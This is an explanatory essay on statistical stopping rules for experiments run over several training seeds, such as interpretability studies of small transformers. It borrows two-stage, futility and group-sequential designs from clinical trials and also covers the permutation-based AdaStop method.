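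*A Selective Approach to Internal Inference* (2015) argues for the other figure. It accepts that the ordinary test controls its false positive rate, but objects that the rate can be much higher among the tests researchers actually run. If every team controlled the rate among those tests, it would hold across the whole field, however many ideas the teams had dropped. The disagreement matters less if teams publish the studies that stopped at the gate, because readers can then also count every study that was started. A team that doesn't plan to publish them should require the mechanism to appear in seven of ten seeds.

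### Moving the gate

The team could have set the gate elsewhere. The table keeps the final requirement of six successes in ten and changes only the gate.

| To continue, the team needs | Uninteresting: passes | Uninteresting: declared | Uninteresting: declared, of those that pass | Common: declared | Expected seeds (uninteresting / common) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 4.7% | – | 96.7% | 10 / 10 |
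| One of three | 65.7% | 4.6% | 7.0% | 96.3% | 7.6 / 9.9 |
| Two of three | 21.6% | 3.3% | 15.4% | 88.1% | 4.5 / 9.3 |
| Three of three | 2.7% | 1.0% | 35.3% | 51.0% | 3.2 / 6.6 |
| Three of five | 16.3% | 3.7% | 22.7% | 92.7% | 5.8 / 9.7 |

With three seeds, a stricter gate lowers the error rate among all studies started but raises it among the studies continued. A team that tracked only the second rate might conclude that a strict gate leads to more false declarations, although it produces the fewest overall.

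Three of three is a bad gate for this study. Compared with two of three, it saves 1.3 seeds on each uninteresting mechanism but misses another 37 per cent of the common ones. The choice between one of three and two of three is closer. The stricter gate saves 3.1 seeds on each uninteresting mechanism and loses 8 points of power, which is reasonable if most ideas fail and missing a good one does little harm. Three of five recovers more than half of that power with 1.3 extra seeds. It is probably the best of these gates for a team that expects many of its ideas to work, provided the team can train five models before it has any results.

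### None of three

Zero successes in three seeds would end the study under every gate in the table, but it would not show that the mechanism does not exist. If the mechanism appears in a fraction p of seeds, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)³. This is 0.8 per cent when p is 80 per cent, 12.5 per cent when p is 50 per cent, and 34.3 per cent when p is 30 per cent. At the usual 5 per cent level, zero of three rules out only mechanisms that appear in more than 63 per cent of seeds.

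The team can rule out that nearly every model learns the mechanism, but it cannot say that the mechanism is rare. It would need nine failures in a row to rule out a share of 30 per cent of seeds, and Gehan needed 14 to rule out 20 per cent. Three successes out of three are equally weak evidence, since they rule out only mechanisms that appear in less than 37 per cent of seeds.

These calculations also assume that the team would recognise the mechanism when it is present. If the important heads are in different places in different models, as in Xu's experiment, a team that removed heads with the same numbers from each model could easily find nothing, even if every model had an equivalent pair.

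### How Simon chooses the numbers

Simon's method uses a computer to search the possible combinations of the four numbers and keep those that meet both error limits. Many combinations usually do, so Simon offers two ways to choose among them. The optimal design has the smallest expected sample size when the drug is no good, and the minimax design has the smallest maximum sample size.

The optimal and minimax designs can differ a good deal. To tell a response rate of 10 per cent from one of 30 per cent with both error rates at 10 per cent, the optimal design starts with 12 patients and may need 35. The minimax design starts with 16 and never needs more than 25. If the drug is poor, the optimal design uses 19.8 patients on average and the minimax design uses 20.4, so the optimal design saves less than one patient on average but may need ten more in the worst case. Simon recommends the minimax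 design in cases like this, when patients arrive slowly, and warns against a very small first stage when patients vary a lot, because the first few may be unrepresentative. This is less of a risk with seeds, because the first three are as random as the last seven, as long as nobody changes the code or the data in between.

Manathunga (2026), in *StatClaim*, recalculated all 102 designs in Simon's tables and used the proof checker Lean to prove that each one meets its stated error limits. Numerical searches also found the same designs, although four of the printed probabilities of stopping early were slightly off.

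For the running example, this search gives the same design under both criteria when false declarations are limited to 5 per cent and power must be at least 90 per cent. The team trains five models, trains three more if at least three of the five show the mechanism, and declares it if at least five of the eight do. The team would declare 4.96 per cent of uninteresting mechanisms and 91.8 per cent of common ones. It would train an average of 5.5 models for an uninteresting mechanism and 7.8 for a common one. The original design needs fewer models for an uninteresting mechanism, 4.5 on average, but it can require as many as ten in total and has less power.

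With so few seeds, the error rates move in large steps. If the team trained ten models without a gate and required five successes, it would wrongly declare 15.0 per cent of uninteresting mechanisms interesting, against 4.7 per cent with six and 1.1 per cent with seven. No threshold gives a rate in between, so a design's actual error rate is usually below the permitted one. Hutson removes the steps by adding a very small random number to the count, which makes the false positive rate exactly 5 per cent and often means the trial needs a few fewer patients. But when the count falls at the boundary, chance decides the verdict, so two teams with identical results could reach opposite conclusions, which would be hard to defend in a paper about one circuit.

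### Limits on wrong stops

Simon's two-stage designs limit the total chance of missing a good drug, but not how much of that chance arises at the gate. Kim and Schell (2019), in *Modified Simon's minimax and optimal two-stage designs*, found that this can produce odd designs. To distinguish a 70 per cent response rate from a 90 per cent one, with a 5 per cent false positive rate and 80 per cent power, the minimax design puts the gate after 23 of 26 patients, so stopping early saves only three patients. When the drug is good, this design still stops at the gate 19.3 per cent of the time. The optimal design puts the gate after six of 27 patients and wrongly stops there 11.4 per cent of the time.

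Kim and Schell therefore add two requirements. The first stage must contain between a third and two thirds of the patients, and the chance of wrongly stopping must be at most 10 per cent. For the same problem, they give a first stage of 11 out of 28 patients and a 9.0 per cent chance of wrongly stopping. The gate in the running example narrowly fails both, because it comes after 30 per cent of the seeds and wrongly stops 10.4 per cent of the time.

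Freitag and colleagues first fix the study's size and final threshold as if there were no gate. They then consider only gates that wrongly stop the study at most 5 per cent of the time, reduce power only slightly and fall in the middle third of the study. Among those, they choose the gate most likely to stop the study when the treatment does not work. In the running example, with ten seeds and a final threshold of six, this method puts the gate after six seeds and requires at least three successes to continue. The team would declare 4.5 per cent of uninteresting mechanisms and 96.1 per cent of common ones, almost the same power as with no gate. But it would train an average of seven models for an uninteresting mechanism, compared with 4.5 under its original plan.

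Their method also has an advantage when researchers ignore the gate. Simon's designs use a lower final threshold because early stops reduce false positives. This makes the stopping rule binding, meaning that the error limit holds only if researchers always obey it. Freitag and colleagues calculated that the false positive rate of Simon's optimal design can rise from 5 to about 7 per cent if they don't. A centre within the FDA has reported several trials that continued past a supposedly binding boundary.

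A team with a favourite circuit is at least as likely to do the same. In the design with five seeds and then three, a team that always trains the last three models raises its rate of false declarations from 4.96 to 5.8 per cent. The design with three seeds and then seven is safe because its rate is only 4.7 per cent even without a gate. Unless the team is sure that it will obey the gate, it should choose a final threshold that would be strict enough without one.

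### Turning a score into a yes or no

All these calculations depend on what the team counts as showing the mechanism. With the running example's losses of 4, 6 and 11 points, the study continues if the threshold is 5 but stops if it is 7, because only one model then shows the mechanism. A team that sets the threshold after seeing these losses is in effect choosing whether to continue.

Slightly loosening the threshold can greatly increase the error rate. Suppose a lower threshold makes an uninteresting mechanism count as present in 40 per cent of seeds instead of 30. With the same gate and final requirement, the team would declare the mechanism 12.1 per cent of the time instead of 3.3.

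Controls can help set the threshold. In their study of autoencoder seeds, Gerasimov and colleagues counted two features as the same if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. A stricter threshold reduced the share of stable features in every type of autoencoder they compared, but the types stayed in the same order. They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 model with random weights and found far fewer stable features over a wide range of thresholds, so their main contrast did not depend on the choice of 0.7. In the running example, the team could score many random pairs of heads and see how often a pair passes the threshold. If that happened in 30 per cent of models, a mechanism that appeared in 30 per cent of seeds would be no more common than expected by chance.

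A seed will sometimes narrowly miss a threshold fixed in advance. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of a two-layer transformer, tested an explicit specification of the mechanism on its main seed. The test required an average discrepancy below 0.0001, and the measured value was 0.000174. The paper kept the threshold and reported a near miss. A gate has to count such a seed as a failure, however close it came. The same seed passed three other criteria, but the paper treats these only as checks that the software worked, because the seed could hardly have failed them. Every seed would pass a gate that used criteria like those.

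*Located but Not Releasable* is equally strict. It archives its thresholds before any measurement, never lowers them afterwards, and states in advance what it will claim after each possible result. In one of the compression pilots, Lu used a t-test instead of counting successes. The gate compared three seeds of the new method with three of the baseline and required a t-value of about 4.5. This uses the size of each effect, but it again assumes normally distributed results.

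Some seeds can't be scored either way. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a language model's training, includes checks that its measurements are valid. One check succeeded in only one of three seeds, so the researchers marked the predictions that relied on it as unscoreable rather than passed or failed. In the running example, a seed can't be scored if the model never learns to continue repeated text, because there is no accuracy to lose.

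The team could count such a model as a failure. If one model in ten were like this, a common mechanism would appear in 72 per cent of seeds instead of 80, and would pass the gate 80.9 per cent of the time instead of 89.6. The team could instead replace the model with the next seed on a list drawn up beforehand, provided it decides to do so before anyone removes the two heads.

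## Stopping early because an effect looks absent

A gate that counts successes does not use the size of each effect. A team that keeps the measured sizes can use them after three seeds to forecast the full study's result. The usual forecast is conditional power, the chance of a significant final result given the data so far and an assumed true effect. Stopping when this chance is low can reduce the study's power very little or a great deal, depending mostly on which true effect the team assumes.

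### Forecasting ten seeds from three

Suppose the team plans to run ten seeds and, as before, expects the results to vary between models with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. It will claim to have found the mechanism if the final z-score, the average divided by its standard error, is above 1.96. If the suspected heads do nothing special, the z-score will exceed that threshold 2.5 per cent of the time. With ten seeds the team has 90 per cent power to detect a true average loss of 3.7 points, so it plans for an effect of that size.

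The first three models give −3.2, 1.0 and 4.1 points. The average is 0.6 points and the standard error is 3.6/√3 = 2.1, so the interim z-score is 0.3. These results are invented, and all the percentages for the running example are calculated assuming bell-shaped variation.

Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025), in *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, explain how to turn such a z-score into a forecast. They begin with the information fraction t, the share of the planned information that is already available. Three equally noisy seeds out of ten give t = 0.3. They then convert the z-score into a B-value:

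b = z√t = 0.3 × √0.3 = 0.16.

The B-value is the sum of the results so far, divided by the standard deviation that the sum of all ten would have. Each new model adds its own independent amount to b, and after the tenth model b equals the final z-score. If θ is the expected final z-score, the remaining seeds add θ(1 − t) on average, with a variance of 1 − t. The chance of finishing above 1.96 is therefore

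Φ((b + θ(1 − t) − 1.96)/√(1 − t)),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

The team knows everything in this formula except θ. For 90 per cent power, the planned effect corresponds to θ = 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24. If the team assumes that this effect is real, its conditional power is Φ(0.56), or about 71 per cent. If it assumes instead that the other seven models will resemble the first three, its estimate of θ is b/t = 0.55, and its conditional power is Φ(−1.69), or about 5 per cent. With the usual cutoff of 20 per cent, the team would continue under the first assumption and stop under the second, given the same data from the first three models.

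### Trusting the current trend

The current trend is an imprecise guide to θ, even though it comes from data. With three seeds, its standard error is 1.8, more than half the planned value. A team that stops when conditional power under the current trend is below 20 per cent will stop whenever z is below 0.69. If the planned effect is real, this rule stops about 14 per cent of studies at that single look. About two thirds of those would have reached significance, so power falls from 90 to about 81 per cent.

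More looks make this worse. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues calculated the effect of applying the current-trend rule at equally spaced looks, including the final analysis, in a trial with 90 per cent power. The share of real effects missed rises from 10 per cent to 14.7 per cent with two looks and to 30.6 per cent with six. The running example misses about 19 per cent with just one interim look because that look comes so early.

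Wrong stops were even more common in simulations of more complicated trials, which count events whose frequency changes over time. *FLEX-CP-DT* (2026) proposes a way to forecast such trials. When 30 per cent of patients had completed the trial, using a cutoff of 20 per cent conditional power led to a wrong finding of futility in 24 per cent of simulated trials with the new method, and in 29 to 34 per cent with versions of an older one. The gap between the methods narrowed at later looks.

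A rule that calculates conditional power from the planned effect is much safer. If the rule stops a study when conditional power falls below Γ, and β is the chance of missing the planned effect without early looks, the chance of missing it with them is at most β/(1 − Γ), however often the team looks. With β = 10 per cent and Γ = 20 per cent, the limit is 12.5 per cent. The limit holds because conditional power is the true chance of success when the planned effect is real, so at least a share 1 − Γ of the stopped studies would have failed anyway. Studies that reach the end and miss the effect would also have failed without early looks. At least a share 1 − Γ of all misses would therefore have happened anyway, and these make up a share β of all studies. The argument doesn't work for the current-trend rule, because its forecast can be 5 per cent when the true chance is 71 per cent.

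Ortega‐Villa and colleagues therefore recommend using the planned effect in the main calculation. At three seeds, however, this rule is nearly useless. The team would stop only if the average were below −3.8 points, which would happen just 3 per cent of the time if the mechanism were absent. The rule would therefore save almost no seeds, although the team would also lose almost no power by using it.

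### A trial that stopped and then succeeded

The lung cancer trial LUME-Lung 2 used the current-trend rule. Patients received standard chemotherapy plus either the drug nintedanib or a placebo, and doctors measured how long they lived without their cancer progressing. The investigators planned to wait for 713 progressions or deaths, which would give them 90 per cent power if the drug lowered the rate of these events by 22 per cent. At a planned look about halfway through, they would consider stopping if conditional power was below 20 per cent.

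In March 2011, after 346 events in a trial of nintedanib, conditional power was 10.3 per cent, and the monitoring board recommended that the trial stop enrolling patients. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues calculate that conditional power at that point would have been 62 per cent under the planned effect. When the investigators locked the database in July 2012, after 498 events, the benefit was significant (p = 0.0435). Patients on nintedanib had gone 4.4 months without progression, compared with 3.6 on placebo, according to *Novel Multitarget Therapies for Lung Cancer and Respiratory Disease*.

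In *Statistical controversies in clinical research*, Lesaffre, Edelman and colleagues (2017) repeated the calculation at other points in the trial. The forecast fluctuated a lot and fell below 20 per cent only at the actual interim analysis. That analysis had also relied on the patients' own doctors to judge whether the cancer had progressed, whereas the final analysis used central reviewers. An interpretability team creates the same problem if it judges its first three models with a quick test and the full ten with a more careful one.

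The case does not clearly show that the board was wrong, because the final p-value was just below 0.05 and the estimated benefit was 17 per cent instead of the planned 22. But the calculated error rates show that the current-trend rule often stops trials of effective treatments, so the reversal is not surprising.

Lesaffre and colleagues suggest confirming a futility result with a second analysis. In the running example, the team could stop only if conditional power under the current trend was below 20 per cent after three seeds and again after five. It would then wrongly stop about 6 per cent of real effects instead of 14, and would still stop 71 per cent of absent ones instead of 75. However, it would use an average of 6.5 models for an absent mechanism instead of 4.7. A single look after five models is slightly better. With a cutoff that also stops 6 per cent of real effects, it would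 stop 77 per cent of absent ones and use 6.1 models on average.

### How trials stop in practice

Many trials stop for futility without a criterion specified in advance. Walter, Han and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early*, found 52 trials whose investigators reported stopping for futility, and 58 per cent of these had no such criterion. In two trials, the investigators reported no interim analysis.

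Walter and colleagues could calculate conditional power for 25 of the trials. Assuming the current trend continued, it was below 15 per cent in 23 of them. Assuming the effect the investigators had planned for, it was below 15 per cent in only eight and above 50 per cent in six. Walter and colleagues conclude that most of the stops were probably reasonable if the early data were representative of what would have followed. That is a large assumption, and it failed in LUME-Lung 2. A survey of stopped trials also can't show how many would have succeeded, because almost none continued to their planned size.

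Too few futility looks can also be wasteful. Walter and colleagues cite an analysis of 33 publicly funded British trials that ran to the end and found no benefit. Ten of them could have stopped early with a single look and a cutoff of 30 per cent conditional power.

### Other places to draw the line

Reverse conditional power avoids having to assume an effect. The team imagines a study that finishes exactly at the threshold of 1.96, and calculates how often such a study would have looked at least as bad as this one after three seeds. The formula is

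Φ((b − 1.96t)/√(t(1 − t))).

θ drops out because, once the final z-score is fixed, the path towards it no longer depends on the true effect. With z = 0.3 the answer is 18 per cent, so the team's poor start would not be unusual even for a study that just succeeded. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues suggest stopping at 2.5 per cent or below. In their calculations, this rule raised the share of missed effects only from 10 to 11.2 per cent with six looks.

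Predictive power averages conditional power over all the effects the team considers possible, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. Suppose the team initially thought the planned effect and no effect were equally likely. A z-score of 0.3 lowers the probability of the planned effect to 26 per cent. Conditional power is 71 per cent if the effect is real and 1.6 per cent if it is absent, so predictive power is 0.26 × 71 + 0.74 × 1.6, or about 20 per cent. A team that began 80 per cent sure of the planned effect would get 42 per cent from the same three models. Researchers therefore need to write down their initial beliefs before they see any results. *Adaptive clinical trial design with delayed treatment effects using elicited prior distributions* (2025) uses a rule of this kind and recommends checking how the cutoff changes a trial's power and false positive rate.

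If the team treats every value of θ as equally plausible at the outset, the formula for predictive power is the same as the formula for reverse conditional power. The two values were close in the LUME-Lung 2 trial, where Lesaffre and colleagues report a predictive power of 18.5 per cent and Ortega‐Villa and colleagues calculate a reverse conditional power of 18.9 per cent. The choice of cutoff can matter more than the choice of method, because by either measure a cutoff of 20 per cent would have stopped the trial and one of 2.5 per cent would not.

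A team can also begin with the errors it is willing to make. A beta spending function sets how much of β, the total chance of missing a real effect, the team may use up by each look. A common family of these functions is

β(1 − e^(−γt))/(1 − e^(−γ)),

where γ controls how early the team spends. With β = 10 per cent, a cautious γ of −4 lets the team wrongly stop 0.4 per cent of real effects by the third seed, and an aggressive γ of 2 allows 5.2 per cent. Aggressive spending requires a larger study to keep the same power. In a four-look example with 85 per cent power, Ortega‐Villa and colleagues found that γ = 2 required about 34 per cent more patients than γ = −4.

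Li, Herrmann and Rauch (2020), in *Optimality criteria for futility stopping boundaries for group sequential designs*, complain that investigators often choose a boundary with little justification. A common choice is to stop if the effect points in the wrong direction, and some software uses this rule by default. They propose the method that Freitag and colleagues later applied to yes-or-no results. In the running example, to limit wrong stops and the loss of power to 5 per cent each, the experimenter would stop if z is below 0.13, which corresponds to an average below about 0.3 points.

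The table compares these gates after three of ten seeds. "Real" means that the true effect is the planned 3.7 points.

| Rule for stopping | Stops if z is below | Real effects stopped | Power | Absent effects stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | – | 90% | – |
| Conditional power below 20%, planned effect | −1.85 | under 0.1% | 90% | 3% |
| Reverse conditional power at most 2.5% | −0.57 | 1% | 90% | 29% |
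| Effect points the wrong way | 0 | 4% | 88% | 50% |
| At most 5% of real effects stopped | 0.13 | 5% | 87% | 55% |
| Conditional power below 20%, current trend | 0.69 | 14% | 81% | 75% |

Stopping when z is below 0.13 is a sensible default for a team with one circuit to test. It ends more than half of the studies with no real effect and lowers power by about 3 percentage points. The three invented models, with a z-score of 0.3, are just above the threshold, so their study would continue.

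These figures get worse if the true effect is smaller than planned. If it were 2.5 points instead of 3.7, the current-trend rule would wrongly stop 30 per cent of studies and the 0.13 boundary would stop 14 per cent. Li and colleagues therefore advise planning for the smallest effect that would matter rather than the one the researchers expect.

### Three seeds are few for a bell curve

The formulas treat the standard deviation as known, but a team usually has to estimate it. Yang, Ham and Jasin (2026), in *Minimizing Type 2 Errors in an Experiment-Rich Regime via Optimal Resource Allocation*, note that a small pilot underestimates the variance more than half the time. With three seeds and normally distributed results, this happens in 63 per cent of pilots, and in 22 per cent the estimated standard deviation is less than half the true one. If the team's estimate were 1.8 points instead of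 3.6, the planned effect would look twice as large relative to the noise, and conditional power under that effect would appear to exceed 99.9 per cent. Yang and colleagues recommend inflating pilot estimates by a correction factor. A team could also take the standard deviation from an earlier study with more seeds.

The final test has the same problem on a smaller scale. With ten seeds and an estimated standard deviation, the team should use a t-test, whose threshold is 2.26 instead of 1.96. Even without a gate, this test's power for the planned effect is about 82 per cent rather than 90, and the team would need about twelve seeds to get back to 90.

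If training produces two clusters of models, a bell curve does not fit them, and a gate that counts successes is safer. A gate can also give the wrong result when a mechanism forms late in training. In Howe's experiment, where the models learned to copy at different times, a gate at 6,000 steps would have counted as failures some models that were about to succeed. Rufibach (2024), in *Futility analyses*, accepts delayed effects as a fair objection to futility looks in medicine and says that trials with such effects need a very carefully designed futility look.

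### What a futility stop shows

Low conditional power means that the study is unlikely to reach significance, but it does not show that the effect is absent. In the running example, even if we treat the standard deviation as known, the 95 per cent confidence interval after three seeds is −3.4 to 4.7 points, which includes the planned effect of 3.7.

Ortega‐Villa and colleagues describe a rule by Freidlin, Korn and Gray that deals with this. Researchers start checking for futility only once an observed average of exactly zero would put the planned effect outside the confidence interval. This happens at an information fraction of (1.96/θ)², which is 0.37 when power is 90 per cent. In an experiment with ten planned seeds, the first check would therefore come after the fourth.

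Ortega‐Villa and colleagues also recommend asking whether a null result at the end would still be meaningful. Investigators stopped a trial of blood thinners for COVID-19 outpatients because only five of 558 patients had any of the events being counted, too few to answer the trial's question. By contrast, an HIV vaccine trial with more than 5,000 participants did answer its question, finding an efficacy of only 6 per cent.

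A team can tell these situations apart by redoing its original power calculation with an updated standard deviation. If results vary by 6 points between seeds instead of 3.6, ten seeds have only 49 per cent power to detect the planned effect. A null result would then be weak evidence against that effect, so stopping is reasonable. If the standard deviation is still 3.6 and the last seven models resemble the first three, the final confidence interval will run from about −1.6 to 2.9 points and exclude the planned effect. Few teams would train seven more models to learn that about a new idea, but the result could be well worth having for a circuit that other researchers already believe in, even though the conditional power was only 5 per cent.

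### Rules that researchers may break

In the running example, a gate that uses the current-trend rule lowers the false positive rate from 2.5 to 1.9 per cent. As in Simon's designs, the team could use up the difference by lowering the final threshold from 1.96 to about 1.82, which would recover some of the lost power. But the gate would then be binding, and if the team always ignored it, the false positive rate would be 3.4 per cent.

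Ortega‐Villa and colleagues advise against using the saved false positives this way, because researchers treat futility rules as guidelines and often have good reasons to override them. The FDA's draft guideline also recommends non-binding rules, since a decision to stop may depend on safety or other information besides the main result. In an interpretability study, such information might be a bug in the code for one of the three models, or a new paper that finds the same circuit elsewhere.

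However, a study's power is harder to calculate when investigators can override the gate. Schüler, Kieser and Rauch (2017), in *Choice of futility boundaries for group sequential designs with two endpoints*, note that nobody can calculate how often a non-binding rule will wrongly stop a study, because nobody knows when the investigators will obey it. They therefore analyse binding rules, but leave the final threshold as strict as it would be without a gate. A team that does the same has a definite rule to follow, and its false positive rate stays at or below 2.5 per cent even if it breaks the rule.

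### When there are always more ideas

When researchers have more ideas than they can test, there is a serious argument for dropping ideas readily, even if this loses more real effects than the gates favored so far. Schmit, Shah and Johari (2018), in *Optimal Testing in the Experiment-rich Regime*, consider an experimenter with an endless supply of ideas who wants to reach the next discovery with as few observations as possible. Every observation spent on a mediocre idea could have gone to a new and perhaps much better one. They prove that the best policy sets a minimum score after each observation, drops any idea that falls below it, and never needs to return to a dropped idea.

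Schmit and colleagues tested the policy on the records of 5,721 baseball players, treating each player as an idea and looking for those with a high batting average. The policy found good players much faster than tests with a fixed sample size, mostly because it rejected players quickly. It also missed most of the good players. They call this the "paradox of power". Confirming a player just above the target takes so many observations that it is quicker to move on and look for an outstanding one.

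Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, reach a similar conclusion from experiments at Netflix. If new tests cost nothing to set up, the company should run many more of them, make each one smaller and accept weaker evidence, though they add that costs complicate this advice. They also describe earlier work showing that many small tests are best when a few ideas have enormous effects, but that putting all users into a single test can be better when such ideas are rare and there are few users. Nobody has good estimates of how often a suspected circuit is exceptionally important, so it is unclear which case applies to interpretability.

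Rufibach argues for futility looks across a drug company's portfolio because stopping a weak project frees money for others. Rufibach also argues that a company most needs a futility look when a drug may only just succeed, against the objection that a look is too risky in that case. Regulators mostly leave the choice to the company because it bears the cost of dropping a good drug.

Yang and colleagues also start from an abundance of experiments but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that missing a real effect is especially harmful when researchers are screening ideas, because a good idea may never get another test. They would divide the available users to maximize the power of the experiment that has the least, which means giving more users to experiments with noisy results or small target effects. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues raise a similar concern about early-stage trials,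 where a missed effect can end all further testing of a treatment that works. They would still accept more aggressive stopping rules in a trial that compares several treatments for a deadly disease such as Ebola.

The disagreement is largely about whether another idea can replace the one that was dropped. Schmit and colleagues assume that it can, since all their ideas come from the same endless supply and any good one will do. This assumption fits a team that screens hundreds of attention heads for anything interesting reasonably well, but it fits the running example poorly, because that team wants to know how small transformers copy text and has one specific circuit in mind. If it wrongly drops that circuit, the next idea will probably not answer the question.

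Stopping by mistake can also discourage other researchers. Walter and colleagues warn of a "freezing" effect, in which a disappointing trial that stopped early makes further trials on the same question less likely. A team can reduce this risk by publishing the three results with the confidence interval, so that readers can see how large the effect could still be.

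## Stopping early because an effect looks real

Unlike a futility stop, an efficacy stop can add false declarations, because it gives the team another chance to find a significant result. If the two heads do nothing special and the team tests at the 5 per cent level after three seeds and again after ten, at least one test will be significant about 9 per cent of the time. This rises to 14 per cent with five equally spaced tests and 19 per cent with ten. As before, the percentages for the running example are calculated. Unless the text says otherwise, they assume normally distributed results with a known standard deviation and count errors in both directions, half of which would favour the team's circuit.

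Szucs (2016) points out in *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* that five tests on separate data would give at least one false positive 22.6 per cent of the time. Repeatedly testing one growing data set raises the false positive rate less, because each test reuses the earlier data and so tends to agree with the previous tests. False positives accumulate fastest in small samples, where one more observation can change the average a lot. Szucs generated a million data sets with no effect, ran a t-test on the first six observations in each, and repeated it after every new observation. By the tenth observation, more than 10 per cent of the data sets had produced a significant result at least once, and by the sixteenth, more than 15 per cent had.

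*Big little lies*, a catalogue of ways to manufacture significant results, reports similar simulations. False positives were more common when researchers started with fewer observations, added fewer at a time, or set a larger maximum sample size. With no maximum, a researcher who keeps adding observations and retesting is certain to get a false positive eventually.

### Dividing 5 per cent between the looks

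Using a stricter threshold at each look can bring the total error rate back to 5 per cent. Pocock proposed using the same threshold every time. O'Brien and Fleming made the first threshold very strict and relaxed it as the data accumulated. Under their rule, the team stops as soon as the B-value is further from zero than a fixed limit, which is 1.98 for two looks and 2.04 for five. The B-value is z√t, where t is the information fraction. Early in a study t is small, so only a very large z-score will reach the limit. Haybittle and Peto suggested requiring p below 0.001 at every early look and leaving the final threshold at 0.05. This raises the total error rate slightly, to about 5.1 per cent with five looks.

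The table applies these boundaries to the ten-seed study with either two looks, after five and ten seeds, or five looks, one after every second seed. Without early looks, the study has 90 per cent power to detect the planned effect.

| Boundary | p-value thresholds, two looks | p-value thresholds, five looks | Power (two / five looks) | Average seeds if the effect is real (two looks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
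| Pocock | 0.0294, 0.0294 | 0.0158 each time | 87% / 83% | 7.3 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.0052, 0.0480 | 0.000005, 0.0013, 0.0084, 0.0225, 0.0413 | 90% / 89% | 8.5 |
| Haybittle–Peto | 0.001, 0.05 | 0.001 four times, then 0.05 | 90% / 90% | 9.2 |

Pocock's boundary saves the most seeds when the effect is real, but it makes the final test harder to pass. A team that reaches ten seeds with p = 0.04 can't claim a result under Pocock's boundary, though it could have if it had never looked early. Raising the maximum to eleven seeds restores the power to 90 per cent, and a real effect then takes about 7.8 seeds on average. The larger maximum is worthwhile if most of the team's ideas work, but if most fail, the extra seed is usually wasted and O'Brien and Fleming's boundary is safer.

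Some small studies outside medicine already use these rules. *Mental rotation, perspective taking, and performance profiling*, a psychology experiment, used an O'Brien–Fleming boundary with four planned looks, one after every ten participants. The p-value threshold was 0.00005 at the first look and 0.0039 at the second. The experiment ended with 20 participants, half the planned maximum.

Both Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's original tables require the team to fix the number and spacing of the looks in advance. Lan and DeMets removed this requirement with alpha spending, which works like the beta spending function for futility stops. The team chooses a function that states how much of the 5 per cent it may have used by information fraction t. A function that roughly imitates Pocock's boundary is

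0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t),

and one that roughly imitates O'Brien and Fleming's is

4 − 4Φ(2.24/√t).

At each look, the team calculates the threshold that uses up exactly the newly available amount. The team can add or move a look, as long as the results don't prompt the change. According to Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework*, the company uses this method for its experiments.

For a first look after three of ten seeds, t is 0.3. Under the O'Brien–Fleming function, the team can stop only if p is below 0.00009. That would happen less than 2 per cent of the time even if the planned effect were real, so the look is almost pointless. Under the Pocock function, the team can stop if p is below 0.021, and the final threshold is about 0.034. The team would stop after three seeds in 30 per cent of studies with a real effect, which would save 2.1 models on average across those with a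 real effect, but power would fall from 90 to 87 per cent. Studies that stop this early also tend to overestimate the effect.

### What three seeds can reach

These figures are too optimistic for a team that has to estimate the standard deviation from the same three seeds. With a t-test, the average would have to be 6.8 standard errors from zero to pass the Pocock threshold of 0.021, 32 to pass the Haybittle–Peto threshold, and 108 to pass the O'Brien–Fleming threshold. The average of the losses in the first invented example (4, 6 and 11 points) is only 3.4 standard errors from zero, even though the losses look convincing.

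A permutation test doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve, but its p-values have a lower limit that depends on the number of models. Suppose the team trains three models on ordinary text and three on text without repetition, and predicts that the first group will score higher. If the training text makes no difference, all 20 ways of dividing the six scores into two groups of three are equally likely. The most favourable division has a probability of 1/20, so the one-sided p-value cannot be lower than 0.05. With five models in each group, there are 252 divisions and the minimum is 1/252, or about 0.004.

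The thresholds in the table are two-sided, so these minimum p-values have to be doubled before comparing them. Three models per group give 0.1, which is too large to pass any of the thresholds. Four give 0.0286, which just passes Pocock's threshold for two looks. O'Brien and Fleming's first threshold for two looks requires six per group, Haybittle and Peto's requires seven, and O'Brien and Fleming's first threshold for five looks requires eleven. With fewer models than its threshold requires, an early look cannot stop the study, whatever the results.

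For a paired design like the running example, the corresponding test swaps the two results within each model, which gives 2ⁿ equally likely patterns for n models. Even after all ten seeds, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. A team using this test can therefore never stop early under the Haybittle–Peto rule.

### AdaStop

Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) designed *AdaStop* for this combination of few seeds and repeated looks at the data. They work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The same algorithm can score very differently from one training seed to the next. They surveyed the papers at a major 2022 conference that used a popular set of simulated robots. Of these 18 papers, 11 used only three to five seeds, and three used more than ten.

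To compare two algorithms with AdaStop, researchers first choose the number of seeds per stage N, the maximum number of stages K, and the total error rate α. The test then proceeds as follows:

1. Train each algorithm on N new seeds and record the scores.
2. Add up each algorithm's scores so far and take the absolute difference between the two totals.
3. Reassign the scores to the two algorithms in every possible way, but only within each stage, and recalculate the difference each time. If there are too many reassignments, use a random sample of about 10,000.
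4. Discard the reassignments that would already have ended the test at an earlier stage. Set the threshold so that the remaining ones exceed it in at most a share α/K of all reassignments, plus any error that earlier stages left unused.
5. If the real difference exceeds the threshold, stop and declare that the algorithms differ. Otherwise return to the first step, until K stages are complete.

This is alpha spending with α divided equally among the analyses, using permutations instead of a normal distribution. With more than two algorithms, AdaStop tests the largest difference first, removes that pair if the difference is significant, and repeats the test on the remaining pairs. Mathieu and colleagues prove that the chance of declaring any false difference is at most α when the algorithms that don't differ have identical score distributions.

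AdaStop was tested on published scores of SAC and TD3, two algorithms that learn to make a simulated animal run. With four seeds per stage and at most five stages, it detected the difference 82 per cent of the time and used an average of 12 seeds per algorithm. Earlier researchers found that fixed tests on the same scores needed 15 seeds for 80 per cent power. The saving is worthwhile, but a single comparison could still take 20 seeds per algorithm.

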